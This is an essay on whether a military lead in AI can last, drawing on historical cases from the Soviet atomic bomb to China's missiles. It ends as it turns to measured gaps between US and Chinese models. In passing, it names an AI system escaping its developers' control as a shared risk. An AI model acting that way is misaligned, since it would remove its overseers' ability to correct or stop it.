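# Military technological superiority and rivals with advanced AI: how long a lead lasts and how trailing states respond

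## What a claim of technological superiority assumes

Military technological superiority is an advantage in weapons, sensors, communications or software that lets one state's forces do things an opponent's forces can neither match nor stop. The United States has relied on such an advantage since the Second World War. It matters most for decisions with long-term consequences, such as which ships and aircraft to choose for the 2040s. Planners who make that choice also decide how few will be enough, often by assuming that their own side is ahead in technology and will stay ahead for the whole period of the plan. That assumption is a superiority claim. The state that is ahead in a given technology is the leading state, and the one behind it is the trailing state. The lead, or gap, is the distance between them, measured in months or test scores.

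Advanced artificial intelligence makes a claim of technological superiority harder to judge, because rivals are developing AI too and most of it comes from commercial firms. One question is whether a state can still count on staying ahead. Another is how a large lead affects the trailing state, particularly whether falling far behind gives it a reason to try risky projects with high payoffs.

### Three offset strategies

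Military planners like technological superiority because the alternative is a larger force, which requires more money and people. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's larger numbers, and American officials count three such strategies.

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, Soviet conventional forces heavily outnumbered those of the United States and its allies in central Europe. Eisenhower estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. These are the usual figures, and they appear in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015), the record of a forum where Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, spoke alongside a NATO general. Europe was still rebuilding and Washington was trying to balance its budget, so nobody was going to pay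 for 92 divisions. Eisenhower's "New Look" strategy cut military manpower and relied on the United States' very large lead in nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The strategy held until the Soviet nuclear build-up made the American nuclear threat too dangerous to be believable.

In the 1970s, American planners wanted a way to stop Soviet armored columns far behind the front without using nuclear weapons. A Pentagon research program that began in 1973 recommended conventional weapons that almost never miss. From 1977, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, had the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combine several technologies into one system, Assault Breaker. Airborne sensors would find the columns, and ground-launched ballistic missiles would scatter anti-tank munitions over them. A demonstration in New Mexico succeeded in 1982. Work told the forum that by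 1984 the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could achieve the same effects as tactical nuclear weapons. The effort also produced stealth aircraft and new reconnaissance systems. The United States never used any of this technology against the Soviet army, the opponent it was designed for. It proved the technology publicly in 1991 against Iraq, a much weaker state whose heavy formations followed the Soviet model.

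Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset in a speech in November 2014. His *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy* (2014) named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing as the fields to search for breakthroughs. The motive was again partly budgetary, since Hagel did not expect the Pentagon to be able to enlarge its forces or simply outspend its rivals. Within two years AI had become central to the strategy. DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reports Work's summary that advances in AI and autonomy would lead to a new era of humans and machines fighting as teams.

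American planners in the 1950s and 1970s knew their adversary and could pick a field in which they expected a lasting advantage. In 2015 Work did not think they were still in that position. The plan was to field some technologies within about five years, develop others for the 2020s, start research for the 2030s, and keep updating indefinitely. Military laboratories had driven the earlier advances, but commercial firms were driving robotics and advanced computing. In its 2018 National Defense Strategy, which Lewik reproduces, the Pentagon warned that rivals would also have access to commercial technology, and that this risked eroding the advantage to which the country had "grown accustomed."

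### Overmatch and the claim for AI

The official term for that advantage is overmatch. The White House (2017) defined it in that year's National Security Strategy as "the combination of capabilities in sufficient scale to prevent enemy success" and to ensure that American troops never have to fight on even terms. Scale is part of the definition, so a few excellent weapons do not amount to overmatch. The White House also conceded that, since the 1990s, Americans had assumed their military superiority was guaranteed and had wrongly believed that technology could compensate for smaller forces. The second belief closely resembles the reasoning behind an offset strategy.

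In *Offset-X Evolved*, Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) define overmatch more concretely as the ability to overpower any single adversary, including China, though not all of them at once. They write for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chairs and Work advises.

Since 2025, officials have made the claim for AI in strong terms. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that it is a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The National Security Strategy of November 2025 lists deterring a war over Taiwan as a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch" (quoted in DefenseScoop). According to The Cipher Brief, the strategy also calls for research to preserve the American advantage in military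 technology, including AI and autonomous systems. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, referred to an existing "lead over our adversaries" in integrating AI.

Not every official text puts so much emphasis on technological superiority. DefenseScoop (2026) found that the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 uses the word "technology" in only one sentence, the one that names AI. The 2022 edition referred to technology in some form more than 70 times. But a word count is weak evidence of what planners believe, because lower-level concepts for how forces would fight may still assume superiority. Ruzic (2026), in the US Army War College article *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reads both the Army's concept of multidomain operations and the joint framework for linking sensors and commanders across the services as assuming technological overmatch.

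*Offset-X Evolved* shows how hard it is to stop thinking in terms of overmatch. Lyons and colleagues call overmatch unattainable and warn that many innovations no longer bring long-lasting advantages. They recommend instead a new offset built on sensors, AI and autonomy. Yet they present their own concept for fighting a war as a way to maintain American "warfighting overmatch."

Much of this argument concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model can drop out of this group without changing, because better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to what a user types. A trailing state can use them to run a model that it could not have trained. A country that is well behind in building frontier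 models may therefore be less far behind in the models its forces can use.

### Four assumptions inside the claim

"We will have the technological edge" sounds like one statement. A plan that depends on it needs four separate things to be true:

1. The lead exists.
2. The lead turns into military advantage.
3. The lead lasts through the planning period.
4. The rival's response does not cancel it.

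The plan fails if any one of the four assumptions fails. If a planner gave each an 80 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones held, the chance that all four hold would be about 41 percent.

Whether a lead exists is less clear than the official language suggests, because people mean different things by a lead. The Department of War wrote of a lead in integrating AI into the armed forces. Ruzic argues nearly the opposite, that American acquisition cannot match the pace at which China adapts and that the American problem is institutional rather than technological. Neither text contains a measured comparison of the two forces, and Ruzic concedes that the account of China is deduced from public signs. Both could still be right that American AI models are better, but evidence for a lead in models does not establish a lead in their military use, or the reverse.

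That difference is the reason for the second item on the list. In Hagel's account, the critical step in the second offset was combining new systems with new ways of fighting. The underlying technology, such as the microprocessor, had developed over decades. Some recent writing skips that step. *The AI Fault Line* (2025), a National Defense University paper, claims that the nation that leads in integrating AI with quantum computing "will not only win future conflicts" but also define the rules of global order. The paper also calls for reforming how the Pentagon buys equipment, which suggests that technical leadership alone would not win wars.

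How long a lead has to last depends on what is being planned. For example, a defense ministry might approve an uncrewed combat aircraft at the end of 2026 for service in 2041, with a design that relies on onboard AI to find targets and react to air defenses faster than the enemy's systems can respond. That 15-year interval is plausible. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The AI advantage has to exist when the aircraft enters service and last for years afterward. Otherwise, the ministry will have bought too few aircraft of the wrong kind.

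Small yearly risks add up over fifteen years. Suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of drawing level each year. The chance that the lead survives all fifteen years is then 0.95^15, or about 46 percent. To be 90 percent sure of keeping the lead, a planner would need a yearly risk of no more than about 0.7 percent. A planner can therefore be confident about next year and still have little reason to be confident about 2041. This calculation assumes a constant risk, but real risks change over time, and nobody knows these numbers for AI.

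A reasonable reply is that the ministry need not keep its 2026 lead, because it can replace the aircraft's software many times before and after 2041 and stay ahead by renewal. Work's endless updating was already a strategy of this kind, and the Department of War now wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. The claim then depends on the state producing new advantages for fifteen years at least as fast as its rival removes the old ones, and on forces being able to absorb them, rather than on a particular advantage lasting. Some parts of a weapon are also easier to renew than others. New software can go into an old airframe, but the airframe's range and the number of aircraft bought are much harder to change. Ruzic notes that in Western programs an early threat analysis sets rigid requirements, which then persist through the life of the project.

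A rival can cancel a lead without catching up. The White House acknowledged in 2017 that adversaries had studied the American way of war and invested in capabilities aimed at its strengths. The White House (2026) wrote that potential adversaries seek asymmetric capabilities "to counter U.S. military superiority," taking that superiority as given. A country with inferior fighter aircraft, for example, can buy missiles that hit the runways. Lyons and colleagues believe that American carriers can no longer safely operate their aircraft within strike range of the Chinese mainland, and that air bases on Okinawa and Guam are vulnerable to Chinese missiles. If they are right, a plan that relies on American aircraft may fail even if those aircraft are still better. Test scores for AI models would not reveal this kind of response, since the trailing state could make it without narrowing the gap in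 models.

### What a lead gives a rival reason to try

The size of a lead also affects which projects make sense for the side that is behind. A gamble here means choosing a project with a small chance of a large gain, and often added danger, over a steadier one.

In a hypothetical case, a trailing state can fund either a steady project that is certain to gain one year on its rival, or a long shot with a 10 percent chance of gaining five years and a 90 percent chance of gaining nothing. The long shot gains half a year on average, so the steady project looks twice as good. If the state is six months behind, the steady project is the better choice, because it is certain to put the state ahead. If the state is two years behind and cares only about catching up with or passing its rival, only the long shot has any chance of success. A state that also values being one year behind rather than two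 has a reason to stay with the steady project.

When a trailing state takes a gamble with poor odds, failure can also harm the leading state. A shared risk is the chance of a disaster that harms both rivals, whoever caused it, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control or a machine's error starting a war. A state's lead can add to shared risks by making such gambles attractive to its rival.

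There is some evidence that pressure makes states more tolerant of risk, but it is limited. Ruzic's main case is Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that costs about $30,000 to $35,000 and that Russia developed under sanctions. Ruzic argues that the constraints pushed Russia to accept higher technical risk, experiment in combat and field weapons before thorough testing. But Russia was also fighting a war, and the effect of the war can't be separated from the effect of the parts shortage. The Lancet is also cheap and was improved in small steps, so a failure meant losing one drone. The case is therefore weak evidence that a state under pressure would stake a national program on a dangerous project with little chance of success.

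A large lead may make rivals more careful about starting a war, as many strategists would expect, because the weaker side expects to lose. Lyons and colleagues describe the years after the Cold War as a time when the disparity between American capabilities and those of other states deterred them. But a state that dares not attack while it is behind may have all the more reason to look for something it could build to end its inferiority.

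## Historical cases: how long leads lasted and what rivals did

In August 1945 the Soviet Union had no answer to the American atomic bomb, so Stalin ordered the development of a Soviet one. American analysts guessed specific dates by which he would succeed, which makes this an unusually well-documented test of a superiority claim. Rivals responded differently to later American leads in precision weapons, missile defense and stealth aircraft, and they have not fully closed some of those leads.

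### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. The monopoly lasted a little over four years, about half as long as American analysts had thought most likely.

In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) writes that projections of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, analysts at the Office of Reports and Estimates, which soon became part of the CIA, expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they doubted that one could come before 1953. From July 1948, they called mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They circulated the same forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

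Other agencies agreed with the CIA's analysts about when the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee (1949), which represented the armed services, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, also gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date in its July 1 estimate. Planners who relied on the most probable date, mid-1953, would have expected four more years of monopoly, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb eight weeks after the estimate. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the test, notes that CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on September 20, three weeks after the explosion. They had so little contact with scientific intelligence that they did not know other officials were already studying the fallout.

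The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months." He was measuring from mid-1950, but the July 1948 estimate had called a bomb by then only "remotely possible" (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*).

Much of the mistake came from misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. The United States and Britain took control of foreign supplies and restricted exports of processing equipment. Analysts concluded that the shortage would hold the Soviet program back. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

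But they did have evidence of the program's size. In late 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. According to Steury, that was enough calcium to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed too little ore for a program of that size, and concluded that the program must be going badly.

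In June 1947 the same office had estimated that, in the worst case, the Soviets would move as fast as the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, and have their first bomb no earlier than January 1950. The bomb came about four months before that. Over the year after the estimate, the analysts had moved to later dates, apparently because they believed the export controls were working. The worst case would have been much more useful to a planner than the most probable date, though worst cases badly misled Washington a decade later.

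Soviet spies in the American program helped close the gap, saving "a year or two" by Burr's estimate. Without them, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953, so espionage can't explain the whole forecasting error. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that began from false beliefs, holds that only immense espionage let the Soviets catch up within four years of the war, which may be right. But the Soviets also had strong nuclear physicists, German specialists and captured uranium, and they knew from the start that a bomb would work. A report by the research organization RAND, quoted in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, even suggested that Americans should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviets took so long.

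They took so long partly because Soviet leaders did not hurry at first. Their wartime program employed about twenty physicists, according to the Nuclear Museum. Stalin and his circle knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project, but the historian David Holloway found that they felt no urgency even when the first American test was imminent (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Hiroshima changed their minds. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, describes how Stalin set up a special committee two weeks later, on August 20, 1945, under Lavrentii Beria, who also oversaw the police apparatus. By the late 1940s hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, were working at the program's sites. Soviet leaders had known they were behind, but they started a crash program only after the weapon was used. The war had also just ended, which freed people and money,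 so Hiroshima may not have been the only cause.

The United States kept its lead after its nuclear monopoly ended. Burr reports that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, the year Eisenhower took office and began to rely on American nuclear superiority. But even a few Soviet bombs affected both sides' decisions before the Soviet Union caught up. Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. In Washington, the loss of the monopoly was one reason for NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that called for massive military spending.

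### The human cost of catching up

The Soviet Union made the plutonium for its bombs at Mayak, a secret site in the southern Urals. The first reactor there started up in June 1948 and failed within months. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* reconstructs how the program's leaders responded.

The reactor held about 150 tonnes of uranium in aluminum tubes. The tubes corroded and leaked, and operators shut the reactor down on January 20, 1949. The design allowed them to drop the uranium into a pool of water below and send it to the plutonium plant. This would have protected the workers, but the fall could damage the thin casings around the uranium blocks and make the blocks useless for a second run. There was not enough fresh uranium to fill the reactor again, and nobody could calculate whether the old load already contained enough plutonium for one bomb.

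Beria, the scientific director Igor Kurchatov and two other officials decided to save the uranium. For 39 days, staff and thousands of prisoners pulled 39,000 radioactive blocks up into the reactor hall and sorted them by hand. Kurchatov joined in and received a damaging dose of radiation. Medvedev believes the operation had more victims than the response to the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Nobody has published figures for the prisoners, so his comparison is a guess, but the decision to save the uranium is well attested. Medvedev quotes the memoirs of the reactor's chief engineer, who wrote that saving the uranium came first and that irradiating the staff was inevitable.

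The harm at Mayak went well beyond this one operation. According to official data in Medvedev's article, doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while the plant was establishing plutonium production, a count that excludes prisoners and soldiers. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that the workforce received an average external dose of around 200 milligray a year or more until 1953, and 5 milligray or less in the last twenty years of the record. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, another study of the workers, describes their average doses as substantially larger than those at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium.

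Mayak also discharged liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages with drinking water. In 1950 about 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that the authorities eventually evacuated about 7,500 people, but mostly after they had received the bulk of their dose. Villagers had kept using the river because the plant's existence was secret.

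It is hard to tell how much of this came from being behind. The rush to the first Soviet test cannot explain the dumping, because nearly all of it came after that test. Standring and colleagues put 98 percent of the radioactivity released into the Techa between December 1949 and November 1951, and *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts about 95 percent between March 1950 and November 1951. Being behind may still have contributed, since the Soviet Union had far fewer bombs and was expanding production. The comparison with Hanford does not isolate the effect of being behind, because the United States was not only ahead but also did not run its nuclear industry on prison labor. Ignorance of the dangers also played a part.

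The reactor failure is better evidence because the shortage of uranium forced the choice. A program with a spare load of uranium could have emptied the reactor safely and started again. In July 1949 a State Department official explained to readers of the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's estimate that leaving uranium longer in a reactor yields more plutonium but adds risk. The official expected the Soviets' short supply to make them "more willing than we have been to take the extra risk." Six months earlier, Soviet leaders had accepted a much greater danger because they were short of uranium.

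Even so, the Soviet bomb project was likely to succeed when its builders cut corners, because they knew a bomb could work and had details of the American design. The harm fell on Soviet workers and villagers rather than on other countries, though leaders willing to treat their own people this way may not take much care over a danger to foreigners.

### Races against programs that did not exist

The American atomic bomb program began with a fear of being behind Germany. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938, and refugee physicists from Europe thought Hitler might get a bomb first. In August 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, who approved a program in October 1941. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project used 0.4 percent of American national income.

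Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?* dates Hitler's decision against a full bomb program to June 1942, before most of the American effort had begun. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. American physicists had considered the same danger, but they calculated that it was remote and went ahead.

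Heisenberg's group never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942. This makes it hard to accept Steury's passing remark that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

The Allies had reason to fear a German bomb at first. Germany had a head start in the science in 1939, and the Allies could not know in 1942 what Hitler had decided. That fear explains less well why the project continued. Medvedev writes that by the end of 1943 Washington and London had heard that the German effort had almost halted, and that by the end of 1944 the war in Europe was clearly going to end without atomic weapons. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the mistaken belief in a race with Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. Nobody can check that figure, but the order of events matters for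 any argument about leads. The United States rushed to build the bomb because it thought it was behind, gained a large lead, and then set off the Soviet crash program by using the bomb.

In the late 1950s American intelligence greatly overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missile force, as it had its bomber force a few years earlier. In 1958 it expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. American officials called this the missile gap, and it helped drive a crash program to build American missiles. In 1961 intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets had only four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing about production.

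In 1949, American officials thought their lead was safer than it was, and in the late 1950s they thought they had lost a lead they still held. A rule such as "always assume the worst" would have helped with the Soviet bomb but made the missile scare worse. Because a state acts on its beliefs about the gap, it can take a trailing state's risks while it is ahead. Deception can change those beliefs, as when Khrushchev's boasts sped up the American missile program.

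### Precision strike and China's missiles

In the 1991 Gulf War, other states watched the United States use guided bombs and stealth aircraft to defeat one of the world's larger armies. They already knew about these weapons, but the war showed what they could do, roughly as Hiroshima had for the atomic bomb. Guided weapons got most of the attention, though they made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used. Skill may have mattered as much as equipment.

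Chinese leaders concluded that their own forces were out of date. In 1993 they adopted a new military strategy of preparing for local wars under high-technology conditions. China could not yet build aircraft like the American ones, but it could build missiles. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* names missiles as one of the few areas in which Chinese applied research was good enough to produce modern weapons. Around 2010 American commanders began to treat the DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile, as an operational weapon.

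American planners left no dated forecast for this lead comparable to the 1949 estimate, but their plans show what they expected. *The Arsenal of Democracy*, a survey of the military balance with China, describes how Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld tried in the 2000s to replace heavy forces with airpower, precision and stealth. According to the survey, Rumsfeld bet on largely the right trends. The programs ran years late, and when they began to produce results nearly twenty years later, China was already adopting the same solutions and fielding new weapons to counter American forces.

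China now has thousands of precision missiles and can quickly make more. The United States has perhaps the best missiles in the world, but *The Arsenal of Democracy* cites public estimates of fewer than 3,000 of its main air-launched land-attack missile and about 400 of its long-range anti-ship missile. The paper argues that the current missile gap is real, although Kennedy exaggerated the one he spoke of. The false alarms of the 1950s are a reason for some caution about this claim, but it is about factories and stockpiles as well as intentions, and satellites make it harder to hide or invent whole missile forces than it was in 1958.

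It is hard to say whether this lead has closed, or when. The best public wargames still suggest that the United States would probably win a large war with China, though with significant losses. American weapons remain better in many respects, but over about twenty years China made it impossible for the United States to use them near the Chinese coast without serious losses.

China did this without gambling. It already knew how to build missiles, and its engineers improved them from one model to the next. China chose this steady work even though it had fallen far behind, probably because it expected steady work to succeed. It only had to keep American forces at a distance, which is much easier than matching them. China did accept a risk that both sides share. The DF-26, a longer-range missile, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so in a war an opponent could mistake one kind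 of launch for the other.

### Missile defense, Burevestnik and Poseidon

Russia's answer to American missile defense looks much more like a gamble. A 1972 treaty had limited defenses against long-range missiles so that each side could be sure it could retaliate. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said the new defenses were meant to stop attacks by terrorists and small hostile states. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, which gave American officials some reason to expect a mild response.

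In March 2018 Putin presented new strategic weapons as Russia's reply to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Two of them are nuclear-powered. Burevestnik is a cruise missile that could in theory fly for a very long time at low altitude and approach from a direction that no radar covers. Poseidon is a giant torpedo that would cross an ocean and attack a coast with a nuclear warhead. The United States had worked on its own nuclear-powered cruise missile but gave up in 1964, because the missile would have spread radiation along its route and ballistic missiles could already deliver warheads to the same targets.

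On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five specialists from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Russian officials described a test involving an isotope power source. Two months later, a US State Department official told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered missile that had been on the seabed since a failed test. Russia has not confirmed this, but the radiation, the victims' employer and the location are consistent with the US account.

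In October 2025 Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours. Norway's military intelligence chief confirmed that a test had taken place. Days later Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the Poseidon's reactor had run. Neither test meant that the weapon was in regular service. Putin said that Russia still had to work out how to use Burevestnik and prepare the infrastructure for it.

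It was doubtful that either weapon would work, and both added a danger that ordinary missiles do not have. A crash at sea or in another country would endanger people outside Russia, so the risk is at least partly shared. It is less clear that an American lead forced Russia to take that risk. The United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, while its last arms treaty with Russia allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so Russia could already have overwhelmed the defense. Russia feared a stronger future defense, which may have seemed closer after January 2025, when President Trump ordered a much larger shield against attacks by major powers.

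Russia also had steadier projects, such as a hypersonic glide vehicle that it declared operational in late 2019. The vehicle carries a warhead, launches on an ordinary ballistic missile, and maneuvers to avoid interception. The hypothetical state in the previous section had to choose between a steady project and a long shot, but a large state can pay for both. Its long shots may be additions to a sound program, and it can start them long before it gets desperate. Prestige and the interests of the design bureaus probably also contributed to Russia's long shots.

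### Why stealth aircraft were harder to copy

The Soviet Union caught up quickly on the atomic bomb. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that rivals used to catch up this quickly but no longer do. Many scholars had assumed an "advantage of backwardness", in which the follower saves the cost of research, avoids the leader's mistakes and spends the savings on improvements. Gilli and Gilli think this works only if the leader's know-how spreads to the follower and the follower can build up the necessary industry fairly easily.

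Both conditions held before the First World War. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906 and made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-made warships in 1905, but in 1912 and 1913 Japan commissioned ships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

Weapons have become far more complex since then. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 of 2006 on 1.7 million and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. With more parts, there are many more ways for them to interfere with one another. In a jet engine, a deviation of a tenth of a millimeter can matter. Engineers learn to deal with such problems through years of trial and error, and a rival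 who copies their blueprints misses much of what they learned.

Gilli and Gilli chose China as a case in which globalization and espionage should have made imitation easy, and Imperial Germany as one in which it should have been hard. Germany nevertheless caught up within a few years, while China was still struggling to match the F-22 in 2018. Chinese hackers had broken into American networks in 2007, 2009 and 2011, according to an article quoted in The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, more than eleven years after the F-22, and its engines fell short of the American ones.

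Older designs also had engine problems. The Gillis explained in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the J-15, a Chinese carrier aircraft, had so little thrust that it could take off from a short ramp only with half its fuel or half its missiles. A commentator in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) thought the article could overturn the accepted view, since it implies that the first-mover advantage may be growing.

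Others were less convinced. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated Gilli and Gilli's article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Michael Horowitz had earlier warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial work, one of the claims that Gilli and Gilli set out to refute. The dispute is partly about which technologies to consider. A jet engine depends on materials, machine tools and experienced workers, while a thief can run some software as soon as they have copied it. Gilli and Gilli's evidence is strongest for large weapons with many physical parts, and it would be risky to extend it to software.

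In *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology. It also acknowledges that advanced systems are hard to copy. Both findings can be true, since China may have gained a great deal from copying without equaling the best American aircraft. Which finding matters more depends on whether a plan requires the United States to have the best aircraft or China to have poor ones.

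The comparison between Germany and China also has a weakness. Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial country, ahead of Britain in steel production, while China in 1991 was poor, so some of the difference in speed must come from where the two countries started. Gilli and Gilli could fairly reply that the need for an advanced industrial base is their point, but then their theory predicts that China will copy faster as its industry improves. That seems to have happened. Since 2018, when their study ends, China has produced J-20s in large numbers, and in December 2024 pictures appeared of two new tailless combat aircraft flying over Chinese cities. Pictures do not show how well an aircraft performs, but China's progress makes the "not yet" in the article's title more important now than when it was published.

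China responded to US stealth aircraft with layered air defenses as well as stealth aircraft of its own, Major Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force officer who studies Chinese aerospace, told Military Times in *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). Ecklebe also thinks that Chinese assessments of stealth often miss how much depends on tactics. Gilli and Gilli accept that countermeasures can be very effective, but set them aside because they only cancel an opponent's advantage, while a state that wants to project power needs the aircraft itself. The leading state's plans can still fail whether a rival counters its aircraft or matches them.

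### Did the Soviet biological weapons program fit the pattern?

The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The program endangered the Soviet Union as well as its rivals, because a contagious disease could spread across borders. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax seldom spreads from person to person, but other Soviet laboratories worked with smallpox and plague, which do spread this way.

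*Are you really in a race?* lists the Soviet biological weapons program among its examples of mistaken races, though the program can also be read as a trailing state taking a terrible risk to catch up. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, so they cheated on it themselves. In fact, President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks.

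The belief probably mattered, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Soviet work on biological weapons dated from the 1920s, long before the United States had a lead. The expansion of the 1970s also had sponsors at home. Soviet genetics had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of modern genetics Stalin had made official doctrine, and scientists who wanted to rebuild the field found that military money was the best way to do it. They could point to a real gap in science to win support for an arms race in which no other country was competing. A wish to catch up also cannot explain why the Soviet Union continued the program into the 1980s, when it was already far ahead in biological weapons.

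The program only partly fits the pattern. Fear of an American lead helped start the expansion, but secrecy, habit and the interests of the people who ran the program kept it going. Because of secrecy, the Soviets also could not inspect American laboratories, and they did not believe the public American renunciation, although it was true. A leading state that gives up a dangerous technology may not be believed unless its rival can check.

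### The cases nobody writes about

All of these episodes are famous because a rival caught up, a reactor failed or a missile exploded. States that fell behind and quietly accepted it leave historians much less to study, and there is no list of them from which to calculate how long an average lead lasts. The Soviet Union itself belongs on such a list, because it failed to cope with American military technology from the late 1970s onward, even though its chief of staff understood early on what precision weapons could do. Anyone who knew only the atomic case would have expected the Soviets to launch another crash program and surprise the Americans again.

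Even in well-known cases, the length of a lead depends on which event is chosen as its end, so someone arguing that leads are short or that they are long can choose an endpoint that supports the claim. The US atomic lead lasted four years if it ended with the first Soviet test, eight if it ended with Soviet production in quantity, and longer if it ended with rough equality. The lead in precision strike lasted about twenty years if it ended with a Chinese missile that could threaten carriers, but it continues if the measure is who would win a war.

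It is even harder to establish causes from these cases. Every trailing state was also secretive and had few checks on its leaders, and we can't observe how the 1940s would have gone if the Soviet Union had had plenty of uranium or if Stalin had led the side that was ahead. The cases are more useful for disproving general claims. The 1949 forecast shows that a confident estimate by well-placed experts doesn't make a lead safe to plan on, and China's missile program shows that a state that has fallen far behind doesn't have to gamble.

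These cases also provide little evidence of how often trailing states take hidden risks, because the states involved hid the results. Soviet and later Russian authorities kept the reasons for the 1949 reactor failure secret until 1995. Moscow blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on tainted meat for thirteen years. If a trailing state has had a serious accident with a new technology in the past few years, outsiders may not know about it yet.

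## Tests of AI models: how large the gap is

A rival's AI is much easier to examine than Soviet progress was in 1949, when American analysts had to rely on ore surveys and shipments of calcium. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a foreign tester can download one and give it the same tasks as an American model. Published estimates of the gap still seem to contradict one another. In 2026 Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best American one. According to State of AI, the Index concluded that the gap had effectively closed. That spring the US government's testing center put the gap at about eight months.

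Both figures can be right. They differ in what people asked the models to do and in the unit of the answer.

### What 2.7 percent means

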